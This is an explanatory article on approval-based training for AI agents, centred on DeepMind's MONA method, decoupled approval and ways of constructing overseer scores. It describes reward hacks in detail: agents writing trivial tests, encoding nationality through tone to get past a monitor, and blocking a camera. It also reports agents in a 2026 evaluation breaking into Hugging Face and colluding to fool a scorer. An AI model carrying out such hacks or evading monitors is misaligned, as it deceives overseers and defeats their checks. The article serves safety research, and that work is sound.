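# Far-sighted approval signals for training AI agents: human ratings, learned value estimates, AI critics and debate

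## Why replace outcome reward with a judgement made in advance

An approval signal is a score that an overseer gives to one step of an AI agent's behaviour during training, before the results are known, based on how much that step should help the task in the long run. The overseer may be a person, a model, or a combination of the two. The usual alternative is outcome reward, which is computed from what happened after the agent acted, such as whether its program ran or its trade made money. A known weakness of outcome reward is that an agent can learn to corrupt the measurement through a series of steps that nobody recognises as tampering. Approval signals can remove the training incentive for such a series, but they also limit the agent to plans whose point the overseer can see. In January 2025, a team at Google DeepMind introduced MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a training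 method that makes this tradeoff explicit.

### How late rewards teach early steps

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. At each step, it takes an action based on its current situation, called the state. The training set-up then gives it a reward, and the state changes. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. For an agent built on a language model, the policy is the model itself. An episode is one pass through a task, and the return is the total reward over an episode, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward slightly for every step of delay.

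Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, so in state $s_i$ the ordinary agent learns to choose

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\bigl(r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}[\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2 r_{i+2}+\dots+\gamma^{T-i} r_T]\bigr)$$

Here $r(s_i,a)$ is the reward for the present action, $r_{i+1}$ to $r_T$ are the rewards for the later steps, where $T$ is the last step, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the ways the episode might go. Long-range planning comes from maximising this sum. For example, a chess program can learn to sacrifice its queen even if nobody understands the move. The sacrifice earns nothing at the time, but if a win follows, the sacrifice is credited for it, and the program becomes more likely to sacrifice in similar positions. In a blog post on *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call this "foresight-via-optimization" and attribute most of the power of reinforcement learning to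 it.

Outcome reward credits earlier steps just as efficiently when the final reward is mistaken. Many tasks people want to give agents have no clear win condition, so designers use a score that only approximates the true value of the result. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. In a single-step reward hack, one undesired action scores highly by itself, as when a chatbot gets good ratings for telling users what they already believe. A multi-step reward hack combines two or more steps, none of which would earn the reward alone. Typically, an early step makes the hack possible, for example by blocking a sensor or weakening a test, and a later step takes advantage of that to get the reward.

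The MONA paper treats multi-step reward hacking as the greater concern. A longer sequence of actions offers more ways to go wrong, its early steps can damage the checks on later ones, and it can lead the agent into situations no human has met. The overseer may also struggle to interpret the agent's strategy. In 2016, the 37th move by DeepMind's AlphaGo in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. In Go, a win settles the matter because the rules define winning exactly. When the score is only a proxy, the overseer often can't tell whether a baffling strategy with a high score is brilliant or a hack.

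### The MONA objective

MONA drops the sum over future rewards and puts a forecast in its place. The agent learns to choose

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\bigl(r_I(s_i,a)+r_A(s_i,a)\bigr)$$

where $r_I$ is the immediate reward, whatever the set-up pays for the action there and then, and $r_A$ is the approval signal. In an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, the co-author David Lindner remarks that $r_I$ is often zero until the task is done, which leaves most of the teaching to $r_A$. Training each step only on its own score is the "myopic optimization" of the name. The approval is non-myopic because the overseer looks ahead when giving it. The change to the training code is small: the team collects whole episodes as usual, cuts them into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward if it is not already there, and runs a standard update.

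Ordinary training credits the preparatory step of a hack with the reward that the hack later produces. Under MONA, the step gets only the reward the overseer gives it, and such steps tend to look odd or pointless to someone thinking about the actual task. The overseer only has to rate the preparation somewhat below an honest alternative, which it can do without detecting the hack. The agent can still carry out long plans as long as each step makes sense to the overseer.

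For MONA to prevent reward hacking, the overseer must judge how promising a step seems without checking what it led to. When the team computed approval by letting a frozen model finish the task and scoring the result, the hacking returned. A MONA agent will nearly always earn a lower measured score than an ordinary agent, because its training does not maximize that score over the episode. It would also struggle to learn anything like AlphaGo's 37th move.

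### Three environments built to be hacked

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three small environments. Both methods received the same feedback in each environment, and the only difference was whether reward passed back to earlier steps. So if the ordinary agent hacks the reward and the MONA agent does not, better supervision cannot be the reason.

In Test-driven Development, the agent (a Gemini 1.5 Flash model) gets a Python problem in plain English, writes ten test cases for it, and then writes a program. A frozen language model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The program's score is the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus a penalty for length. This imitates a developer who has no trustworthy way to check the work and relies on the agent to provide one. The test score has a tenth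 of the weight of the program score, so under ordinary training a test suite affects the reward far more through how easy it is to pass than through its quality.

The agent under ordinary training learned this after roughly 500 updates. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that called Python's sorting function. Leaving out that call also reduced the ordinary agent's length penalty by 0.016, at 0.002 per character. Later in training, the ordinary agent switched to programs that returned a constant. Over ten runs of each method with different random seeds, ordinary training reached the higher measured score, but MONA did clearly better on tests that weren't used in training.

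Two things qualify this result. First, the model already wrote Python too well for training to improve it, so the team prompted it to act as a bad programmer. Without that prompt, the ordinary agent still learned to hack, but the MONA agent learned nothing new. Some of MONA's improvement on the held-out tests is therefore probably recovery of a skill that the prompt had suppressed. Second, Filan asked why a MONA agent would avoid trivial tests, since a trivial test can be correct and earn full marks. Lindner answered that nothing in the training pushes the agent towards them, and that the rating model, though instructed to look at correctness, probably favours fuller test suites a little. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA's success here may well depend on an overseer that slightly prefers non-trivial tests. If the overseer were indifferent, whether the agent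 wrote trivial tests would depend on its habits before training.

Loan Applications also has two steps. The agent first rewrites a synthetic loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalizes any mention or hint of it. The agent then accepts or rejects the loan based only on the rewritten text. The team generated the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicts the correct answer 70% of the time, while nationality (English or Welsh) always predicts it. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore be right at most 70% of the time. The reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so such an agent can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A higher average is evidence that the rewritten text still reveals nationality.

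Across five seeds per method, the MONA agent settled at about the ceiling, while the ordinary agent went well past it to a near-perfect score. The monitor barely penalised either agent. To test whether the agents were using nationality, the team changed only the nationality on each application, keeping the correct answer the same. The ordinary agent's score fell steeply, which shows that it was using nationality despite the monitor, while the MONA agent's score did not change. When the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, the ordinary agent behaved much as before, which suggests that the penalty had little influence on it.

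It is less clear that the loan hack was a multi-step hack from the start. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by passing the agent's rewritten applications to an untrained copy of the model for the final decision. Early in ordinary training, the copy did nearly as well as the agent, so the rewriting step alone accounted for most of the agent's performance. The agent pulled ahead of the copy only later, a sign that its two steps had adapted to each other. A single-step hack can apparently become a multi-step one as training continues.

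The remaining environment, Camera Dropbox, is a toy: a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The designer wants one box in the hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the reward is one point per box, so an agent that first pushes a box into the camera's line of sight can score twice. The agent delivered a single box when training looked one step ahead, but learned to block the camera when training looked far enough ahead to connect the blocked camera with the extra point. A neural-network version showed the same difference, averaged over ten trials. In a further experiment, the team started with a policy that always hacked, and training with MONA removed the hack. MONA might have worked only by keeping the agent from ever trying the hack, but this agent was trying it from the start. However, the approval in this environment came from the value estimates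 of a policy that already did the task as intended, and no real project would have such a policy.

These results show that passing reward back through time can be enough, with everything else equal, to turn a well-behaved agent into a hacking one, but not how often that happens. The language-model tasks are two steps long, and the team chose them because they can be hacked. The team had also tried more realistic settings but couldn't get any kind of multi-step reinforcement learning to work well in them. In another environment, a series of auctions, the team expected ordinary training to teach the bidding agents to collude and MONA to prevent it. The ordinary agents experimented with collusion, then drifted back to bidding honestly, as the MONA agents did.

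### What the theorem covers and what it leaves open

The argument for MONA also has a formal version, which uses causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, arrows show what affects what, and certain nodes stand for the agent's decision and the quantities its training maximizes. An agent has a control incentive on a node if it could do better by controlling that node directly. We can test for this incentive by checking whether a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the node, to a quantity the training maximizes.

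Under ordinary training, an action affects the present state and, through it, every later state, and the reward from each state counts towards training that action. The agent therefore has an incentive to control all of these states. Under MONA, the action still affects later states and rewards, but they do not count towards training that action. By Theorem 3.1, a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to control its present state, its immediate reward and its approval, but no incentive to control later states or rewards. The proof consists of following the arrows in a diagram of these effects, where no path through a later state leads to a reward that counts. The diagram is the weak point, because an approval signal that depends on later events adds arrows that the theorem assumes are absent.

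Judging actions in advance does not prevent single-step reward hacks. In the Test-driven Development environment, the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected output, which required no preparation. The length penalty removed the incentive to do this. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are easier to catch and usually less dangerous, because a designer can keep each step small enough to limit the damage. They offer this as a practical judgement, and it does not follow from the theorem.

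The agent has an incentive to control approval itself. If a persuasive explanation makes a rater think well of a bad step, training will reward the explanation. Filan raised a subtler case with Lindner, which goes back to a 2020 essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Suppose the agent is writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, predicts that the finished book will sell, and approves, without noticing that the book they imagine is propaganda. The agent is then rewarded for a multi-step hack because the overseer foresaw its result. Lindner granted that a policy of this kind could score as well as any under MONA, but he doubted that training would find it. The danger arises only when an overseer foresees the good result but not what is wrong with the way the agent would reach it. Lindner thinks this combination is rare, but Filan could think of several ways it might arise. For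 example, the agent could hand the work to another optimizing system whose methods the overseer cannot follow.

The theorem concerns only what training rewards. A model may also have goals from its earlier training, or may generalize from its rewards in an unintended way. Such an agent could reason about its own future and choose a step now that commits it to a later course of action. Farquhar and colleagues call this a reasonable concern, and add that the path to a multi-step hack might happen to look best to people at every step. MONA offers no guarantee against either problem.

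### From approval-directed agents to MONA

Farquhar and colleagues credit the idea to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose 2014 essay on approval-directed agents had the similar aim of training agents on approval instead of outcomes. Jonathan Uesato and co-authors worked on related proposals, including decoupled approval (2020) and a 2022 study of maths word problems that compared feedback on the reasoning with feedback on the answer. Otherwise, the idea spread largely through conversation. A reader commented on the MONA blog post that he had once written up the same idea as "process-based supervision". He said he had heard it from Holden Karnofsky, who he believed had heard it from Christiano. A MONA co-author agreed that it was the same idea.

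By then the phrase had changed its meaning. Lindner told Filan that some people had once meant exactly MONA by it, but that "process supervision" now usually means giving a score to each step and still optimizing the sum of the scores. Anyone assessing a training set-up should keep these apart, because what the feedback looks at and how far reward travels back are separate choices. The ordinary agents in the MONA experiments were, in effect, trained with process supervision in the current sense. They had a score for every step, and they hacked anyway. (Lindner gave the new name about two years before it drifts as well.)

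### Whether current systems need it

Farquhar and colleagues judged MONA "probably unnecessary" for the systems of January 2025. They thought developers could still detect and patch reward hacking before it did great harm, and they advised better monitoring first. They made an exception for safety properties where even a low rate of disguised failure would be unacceptable and the monitor is not fully reliable. In the discussion under the blog post, one author added that there was not much serious reward hacking at all, let alone the multi-step kind.

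In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The research nonprofit METR sent investigators, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, puts the number of agents at about 1,200 and reports sustained joint efforts to make the evaluation's scorer accept cheats. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the break-in apparently served the agents' research into that scorer, though the investigators relied heavily on one of the models involved to sift the records and were not confident that they would have caught it lying. The incident doesn't test MONA, because it happened during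 an evaluation and an agent may pursue a score for reasons other than multi-step outcome reward in its training. But it makes the advice of January 2025 look dated, since the MONA team had to build artificial environments to observe this kind of sustained work on a scoring mechanism.

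## What to ask of an approval signal: foresight and independence from outcomes

MONA relies on the overseer, rather than the training algorithm, to look ahead, so the agent's quality depends on the quality of the overseer's scores. The scores should favor the steps that actually help, which takes foresight. They should also depend as little as possible on the measured results of the agent's actions, because a reward hack gets its reward through those results. These aims conflict, since watching what happens is the easiest way to learn which steps help.

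The conflict appears in an invented example where an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, as in Test-driven Development. At the first step, it can write thorough, trivial or unusual tests. The unusual tests work very well, but few reviewers would immediately see why. The score measures how well the program does on the agent's own tests, so trivial tests earn full marks.

| Tests the agent writes | True value of the resulting code | Measured score | One judge's forecast of the measured score |
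|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Trivial | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Unusual | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

### Measuring foresight

Foresight is how well an approval signal ranks the possible steps by their true value. We can measure it by the true value lost when the agent takes the highest-scored step instead of the best one:

$$\text{loss}(s)=\max_a V(s,a)-V\bigl(s,\arg\max_a A(s,a)\bigr)$$

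Here $V(s,a)$ is the true value if the agent takes step $a$ in situation $s$, and $A(s,a)$ is the step's score. If the step also earns an immediate reward, $A$ should include it, because MONA trains on the sum of reward and approval. In the example, outcome reward is highest for the trivial tests, so the loss is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65. If an overseer distrusts the unusual tests and ranks the thorough ones first, the loss is only 0.15.

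This measure ignores any error that doesn't change which option ranks first. An overseer who scores all three options 0.3 too low loses nothing, but one who scores the thorough and unusual tests correctly and gives the trivial ones 0.96 loses the full 0.65. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to foresight. Training makes the problem worse, because the agent tries many steps and learns to repeat the ones that score highest, including any that the overseer overrates. A fair measurement has to include the odd steps an agent might find as well as the sensible ones a person would write. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) likewise treats approval as a ranking: the action the human prefers must get the higher score, but the score need not estimate any particular quantity.

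A step's value also depends on what follows it. Trivial tests would do little harm if a careful programmer wrote the code next. Their true value is 0.30 because this agent then writes code that merely passes them. Anyone measuring foresight therefore has to decide who completes the task, and if the agent does, the true values may change as it trains.

Farquhar and colleagues varied the foresight of the approval signal in Camera Dropbox, the small grid where an agent can block a camera and score twice. They took the approval from a policy that already did the task properly and added random noise to imitate a worse overseer. As the noise grew, the agent trained one step at a time did the intended task less consistently. Optimizing over several steps partly made up for this, and even with a lot of noise the team could find a horizon at which the agent did well without hacking. With no approval,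 the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task but avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval, so a bad enough approval signal can apparently be less safe than none. However, human and model overseers make systematic errors, which random noise does not imitate.

### How results reach the score

Outcome dependence is how much the results of the agent's actions shape the approval signal, whether the overseer observes, simulates or predicts those results. It is harder than foresight to express as a single number, so the practical approach is to list every way that results could affect the score.

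The most obvious one is an overseer who sees later states. A little of this may do no harm. One reply under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues considered an agent booking a restaurant table, where an inattentive overseer mistakenly approves a click on the menu. It recommended showing the overseer the screen that follows each action, which would prevent many such mistakes. The danger grows as the overseer sees further ahead. An overseer who reads the whole episode and then scores each step by how things turned out is manually passing the final result back to the early steps. If a hack fools this overseer at the end, the steps that prepared for it earn approval too.

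Results can also come from rollouts, in which a person or program continues the task from the agent's step to the end. The score still depends on what happened in the rollout, even if it ran in a simulator and the agent under training took no part.

If the approval signal comes from a trained model, its training data may include outcome labels. A model trained on those labels scores a step without access to its result, but it has learned which kinds of step led to good outcomes in earlier episodes. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues rule out step scores that designers reverse-engineer from outcomes.

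Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried an approval model of this type. He trained one classifier to predict whether a step would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to the hack, and used the difference as approval. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with approval computed from the ideal policy. The absence of hacking is therefore weak evidence of safety, since an agent that mostly fails at the task has few chances to hack it. Heath attributes the failure to too little training, which is plausible because the run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. His labels also identified the hacks, and a designer who could do that on a real task would have less need of MONA.

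Human raters who hear after each round which steps led to high scores will also tend to favour those steps next time, whether or not they understand them. An overseer model that developers retrain on task success will tend to do the same. A reader of the blog post proposed something close to this, in which a trusted weaker model learns from results how to use a stronger model's advice. One reply predicted that the weaker model would learn to accept all the advice and would stop being a constraint.

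Finally, an overseer can predict the measured score accurately without observing anything. The judge in the table has seen no code or results. It underestimates the score of the trivial tests by 0.10, but still ranks them first and loses the same 0.65 as outcome reward. The theorem behind MONA does not rule this out. Its assumption that later events don't affect the approval holds here, because the judge scores the tests before any code exists. The agent still has an incentive to write trivial tests, because they raise its approval.

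Predicting results is harmful when the judge predicts a measure that the agent can inflate. An overseer who predicted the true value perfectly would choose the unusual tests and lose nothing, but many judges will probably mix the two. Suppose a judge knows both quantities exactly and takes a weighted average, with weight $w$ on the measured score and $1-w$ on the true value. The trivial tests then score $0.30+0.70w$ and the unusual tests $0.95-0.05w$, so the trivial tests win once $w$ exceeds about 0.87. If the judge doesn't see the point of the unusual tests and ranks them last, the trivial tests only have to beat the thorough ones, which score $0.80-0.10w$, and they win once $w$ exceeds 0.625. With these numbers, less leaked outcome information is enough to mislead a judge with weaker foresight.

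### Approval from forecasts

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety, from an overseer's private forecast to a full copy of ordinary training. Each rewards the agent for something different.

In the most cautious version, the overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves the agent's step if it would help. The agent gets no approval for hacks that only it could complete, but it also gets none for good plans that the overseer could not carry out. For example, an overseer who wouldn't know what to do with the unusual tests would give them a low score.

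This is probably stricter than necessary, because people can often recognise a good plan they could not have produced. So in the second construction, the overseer assumes the agent will carry on with the task and predicts how useful the step will be, without seeing what the agent does next. The agent gets approval for any step whose usefulness the overseer can recognise. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, and say their main experiments use this type of approval.

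How much the second construction gains depends on how much better people are at judging plans than at making them. In his interview with Filan, Lindner said that he often thinks a student's research proposal is a great idea, though he would not have come up with it himself. Filan, who follows computer Go, made a related point about AlphaGo's 37th move. In the video of the game, Lee Sedol thinks hard about the move, and the commentators begin to see its purpose, though not that it is clearly the best move. Some opening moves by Go programs make sense to people only after they play out the next ten moves or so. An overseer with time to explore an agent's steps might therefore approve some that no human would have taken. These are impressions, though, and nobody in the conversation could say how much better than its overseer a MONA agent would become.

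In the third construction, the overseer has a more powerful predictor make the forecast, such as a research team or a prediction market. Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay out according to a later result, and the price serves as the group's forecast. The agent earns approval for whatever the predictor expects to do well. The agent can use any plan that the predictor understands, but this adds the risk that the forecast doesn't reflect what the overseer wants.

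Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the problem with the loan task, where the agent summarises an application and then decides on the loan from the summary. Suppose the contracts pay out according to the reward for that decision. Decisions based on a summary with no information about nationality earn an average reward of 0.4, while decisions based on a summary with nationality encoded in its wording can earn nearly 1. Traders who notice the hidden signal will bid up the price of the second summary, and an overseer who looks only at the price will approve it without learning why the price is high.

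This can happen even if every trader who notices the signal disapproves of it. The contract pays for predicting the reward correctly, so a trader who finds the hack can expect to profit by buying and to lose money by selling in protest. It could also happen if no trader understands the hack. One trader might know that summaries with a certain tone do well, and another that the decision-maker responds to tone, without either connecting this with nationality. A reader of the blog post similarly objected that traders may correctly expect a good result without knowing how it will come about. The objection matters because Farquhar and colleagues list prediction markets in the post among the acceptable sources of approval, without warning there about this failure.

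Lindner told Filan that a market might still work if none of the traders thought of the bad route, but might fail if some did. This is a problem because the point of using a market is to bring in people who know more than the overseer. A designer could make the contract pay out when a panel later endorses the result, but traders would then forecast the panel's verdict, including in cases where the agent fools the panel. Settling the contracts also requires running some tasks to the end, which shows the traders what pays.

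### Approval from playing the task out

The fourth construction replaces the forecast with a rollout. After the agent's step, the overseer completes the task, either in an accurate simulator or in the real environment, and the reward the overseer gets becomes the agent's approval. The agent therefore earns approval for leaving the overseer in a position to score well. This removes the reward for hacks that the overseer would almost never complete. But an overseer can complete a hack without realising it, and the agent has an incentive to nudge the overseer into doing so.

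Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the loan task, using as overseer a frozen model, whose weights stay the same throughout training. They compared two agents, both trained myopically with MONA. For the first, a language model rated the agent's summaries, and the ratings served as approval. For the second, the frozen model read each summary and accepted or rejected the loan, and the reward for that decision served as approval. The second agent could not prepare anything for its own later use, because the frozen model made the decision in the rollout.

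The agent still learned to hack, by conveying the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, which the frozen model responded to. Such a signal can be subtle. In two summaries by an agent from the ordinary training runs, both applicants had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The summary for the Welsh applicant described this as a very low debt-to-income ratio, while the one for the English applicant warned that it left very little disposable income. A model that hadn't learned any scheme could easily accept the first application and reject the second.

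The team repeated its earlier test, which changes only the nationality on each application, and found that the hack had returned. If a summary reveals the nationality perfectly and the decision follows the nationality, this change makes every right decision wrong and lowers the average reward from +1 to −1. Under rollout approval, changing the nationality changed the decisions, so nationality was causing them.

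Whether this is still a multi-step hack is debatable, since the trained agent takes only one of the steps. The rollout had in effect turned a two-step hack into a single step that scores highly by itself, and MONA does not prevent such steps. The experiment used one frozen model and a signal with two possible values, English or Welsh. Lindner told Filan that an agent is much more likely to find a signal like this by accident than one that carries more information. The experiment shows that approval from rollouts can bring hacking back, but it did not measure how often this would happen in larger tasks.

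In the fifth construction, the agent itself completes the task in a simulator, and the overseer bases approval on the consequences. If the simulator is perfect, the agent earns approval for much the same behaviour as under ordinary training. The remaining safety benefit comes from the simulator's gaps, because a hack that relies on a real-world feature missing from the simulator earns no approval.

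Simulation may also help because the person judging the simulated future has not yet been affected by it. Lindner gave Filan the example of a simulation in which the overseer takes a chemical and later approves of the agent's work. The overseer would probably be more suspicious after watching the simulation than after actually taking the chemical. Liang and co-authors (2025) propose using simulated consequences to stop raters from rewarding flattery. Farquhar and colleagues reply that such hindsight can reintroduce multi-step hacks, and they would rather deal with flattery by other means.

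In the sixth construction, the overseer plays the task out in the real environment, observes the final reward, and calculates each step's credit just as the usual algorithm would. The overseer then approves exactly what ordinary training would reward, so MONA has no benefit. Using an up-to-date estimate of the agent's own future reward as the approval signal has much the same effect, even if nobody plays the task out.

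Farquhar and colleagues offer this list as an illustration and leave it to others to test the order. Their ranking of delegation to a better predictor ahead of rollouts by the overseer looks doubtful. A market that accurately predicts the agent's measured score also rewards hacks that only the agent could complete, while a rollout by the overseer rewards only hacks that the overseer might fall into. Whether delegation is safer seems to depend on what the predictor predicts. A research team that investigates whether a step is a good idea could be much safer than a market that predicts the score, though both are examples of the third construction.

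### Decoupled approval

An action can also interfere with the scoring itself, for example by altering the rating software or changing what the rater wants. Uesato and colleagues designed decoupled approval for this problem. Like MONA, it trains each step only on approval, with no credit from later steps. In each situation, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, and the overseer scores the other, called the query. Training then makes the query more or less likely according to its score.

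Suppose the agent can press a button that adds 10 to any score. If the overseer scores the action taken, pressing the button earns an extra 10 and the agent learns to press it. With decoupling, a press adds 10 to the score of the query, whatever it is. The agent is no more likely to press the button when the query is "press the button" than when it is a useful action, so on average all queries gain equally and their ranking does not change.

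In the mathematical version, $\delta(s,k)$ is the honest approval for query $k$ in state $s$, and $c_{s'}$ is the amount that tampering adds to the score in the next state $s'$. The gradient $\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$ is the direction of change that makes the query more likely. Because the agent draws the query independently of the action that leads to $s'$, the average update splits into two parts:

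$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta(s,k)\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\bigr]$$

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to one, so raising some lowers others. This leaves only the honest approval. If the query were the action taken, as in ordinary training, the split would not hold and the agent would learn to maximise approval and tampering together. Uesato and colleagues also ran experiments in REALab, a simulated 3D environment for studying tampering. The standard algorithms learned to tamper, while the decoupled ones avoided it and still performed the task well.

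The proof depends on two strong assumptions. Tampering must add the same amount to the score whatever the query, so the proof doesn't cover actions that win a rater over to one particular kind of proposal. The approval must also be accurate before any tampering, which was true in the experiments because the team generated the approval artificially. Some restriction on tampering is unavoidable, because no training method could learn from the scores if the agent could replace them all with the same constant.

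Decoupling therefore addresses a weakness that MONA leaves open, the agent's incentive to control its own approval, but only when the agent gains that control by carrying out an action. It does not stop a persuasive explanation inside the query from swaying the judge, or correct a judge who forecasts the wrong thing. In the invented example, the judge gives trivial tests 0.90 whether the agent writes them or only proposes them. Farquhar and colleagues call their frozen-model rollouts conceptually related to decoupled approval, since both take the score from something other than the agent's own future reward. But the loan result does not contradict the proof, because the proof assumes accurate approval and the rollouts gave high scores to summaries that the designer would reject.

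A simpler protection is for the overseer to score each action before the agent carries it out. Uesato and colleagues use this arrangement to explain their idea but consider it impractical because the agent must wait for every score. Decoupling lets the overseer score the queries later. That could help a MONA set-up that collects whole episodes before scoring them, since an action may already have influenced the rater by then.

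### A judge who foresees the score but not the hack

In Filan's retelling of Richard Ngo's objection, people give approval by imagining the future and rating what they imagine. In the example of the propaganda book, the imagined propaganda might even convince them. The objection applies even to an overseer who never sees a result and whom nobody has tampered with.

The risk arises when an overseer foresees the high score but not the bad means of reaching it. Filan gave the example of an AI that proposes a new corporate structure, where the overseer correctly predicts large profits but doesn't notice the shady dealings that would produce them. An overseer who didn't foresee the profits would have no special reason to approve the proposal, and one who also foresaw the shady dealings would disapprove.

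Lindner doubted that training would find such a plan. Training makes small changes to a model that isn't already planning a hack, and each change would have to earn approval. Filan answered with an admittedly unrealistic story in which an AI that makes chemicals happens to produce one that leaves its overseer slightly woozy and content. The overseer foresees being pleased later, takes this as a good sign and approves now. Slightly stronger chemicals then earn slightly more approval, so small changes lead all the way to the hack. Lindner could not say why this would fail in the story, but thought the outcome reward was leaking into the approval.

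The test-writing example suggests that the need for small changes gives limited protection. The judge who forecasts the measured score is the type of overseer Filan worries about, and trivial tests are easy to write. An agent that occasionally writes them early in training would get a higher score each time, with no long sequence of steps to discover. Lindner's argument is stronger for hacks that need several preparatory steps, since each step must score higher than an honest alternative and one sceptical score could interrupt the sequence. But this assumes that the overseer's mistakes are fairly independent. If every score relies on the same mistaken forecast, all the scores will be too high.

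Much then depends on whether such overseers are as rare as Lindner thinks, which probably varies with how they make their forecasts. Someone who reads ten copies of the same test can see what is wrong with them at least as easily as they can see that the code will pass. Filan accepted that an overseer who carefully imagines the mechanism might avoid the problem. But a model trained on records of which tests led to high scores can learn that trivial tests raise the score without learning why. Lindner's optimism seems reasonable for a person who reasons from the step to its result, but much less so for a predictor whose accuracy comes from records of the measured score. More data can even make such a predictor more dangerous, if it previously could not tell that the hack would raise the score.

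Human overseers are most vulnerable when the agent hands the work to another optimizer, such as a program, a company or a person. They can check that the instructions it gets describe a good result, but not how the optimizer will achieve it. Lindner argued that approving such a step means approving in advance any method that produces the specified result, which brings the outcome reward back in. An overseer could refuse to approve the creation of further optimizers, but Filan pointed out that they are hard to recognise, since even talking to a friend is a little like creating one. Lindner agreed that a designer has to keep this kind of reward out of the approval signal, but said he had no general method for doing so.

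## Ratings by people

The most direct way to get an approval signal is to ask a person who knows the task. The designer decides what the rater sees and what question they answer. Both choices affect how much the scores reflect the rater's foresight and how much they reflect information about actual outcomes.

### What the rater sees

The rater needs at least the task, the history of the episode and the proposed step. The history also limits the damage from mistakes. In the discussion under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, one of the authors returned to the example of a rater who approves a wrong click while the agent is booking a restaurant table. At the next step, the rater can see the click in the history and approve going back, and is unlikely to repeat the mistake immediately. The author expected an agent trained this way to be somewhat inefficient, but not useless.

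The same author recommends showing the rater the next screen, but this gives the agent a reason to control that screen, because it affects the agent's approval. For example, an agent that can print to the screen could print a false message of success. The risk grows with the size of the step. The author suggested letting a computer-using agent take perhaps 100 small actions per step, in which case the next screen shows the result of all 100. At the last step of a task, the next screen shows the task's outcome. A cautious designer might show the next screen only where a competent rater could have predicted most of it, such as the page that a link opens.

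The rater can also read the agent's explanation of the step. Farquhar and colleagues allow this but warn that it makes single-step reward hacks more likely.

A commenter on the blog post proposed a fuller protocol for rating steps of written reasoning. The rater gets a problem, an intended solution, the reasoning so far and two possible next steps, and chooses the better step. The intended solution improves the rater's foresight without revealing the results of the agent's actions. But it exists only for problems someone has already solved, and it may bias the rater against other good solutions.

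### Who finishes the task?

The question "Will this step help?" is ambiguous because the answer depends on who finishes the task. In a takeover question, raters estimate $Q^H(s,a)$, the expected value if the agent takes step $a$ in situation $s$ and the rater then finishes the task. In a carry-on question, they estimate $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected value if the agent takes the step and then continues with its own policy $\pi$.

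The takeover question is safer because the answer doesn't depend on the agent's later behaviour, including any hack that only the agent could complete. It is also more restrictive, though the agent can still outperform the rater. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the reward an expert would go on to earn, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert from every state. This is because at each step the agent picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. But it gets no credit for a plan that needs two unfamiliar steps in a row, since the first is useless to a rater who wouldn't know to take the second.

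The takeover question can also understate differences that matter when the agent continues the work. A careful programmer who would write sound code regardless of the tests might honestly rate trivial tests 0.80 and thorough ones 0.85. If the agent writes the code, the true values are 0.30 and 0.80. The order is still correct, but careless rating could easily obscure a margin of 0.05. The carry-on question would show the larger difference if the rater knows the agent's habits. A designer could ask both questions and use the lower answer, which would withhold approval from hacks that only the agent could complete and from steps that are harmless only if the rater takes over.

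### Foresight in everyday praise and blame

Research on training agents with human feedback began long before MONA, and it suggests that people look ahead without being told to. One early method, TAMER, relies on the trainer to consider the long-term implications of each action, according to *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021). TAMER learns to predict the trainer's feedback, then chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback and ignores any feedback that might come later. In simulations on a small grid, it did poorly when the feedback was only the immediate reward for each move.

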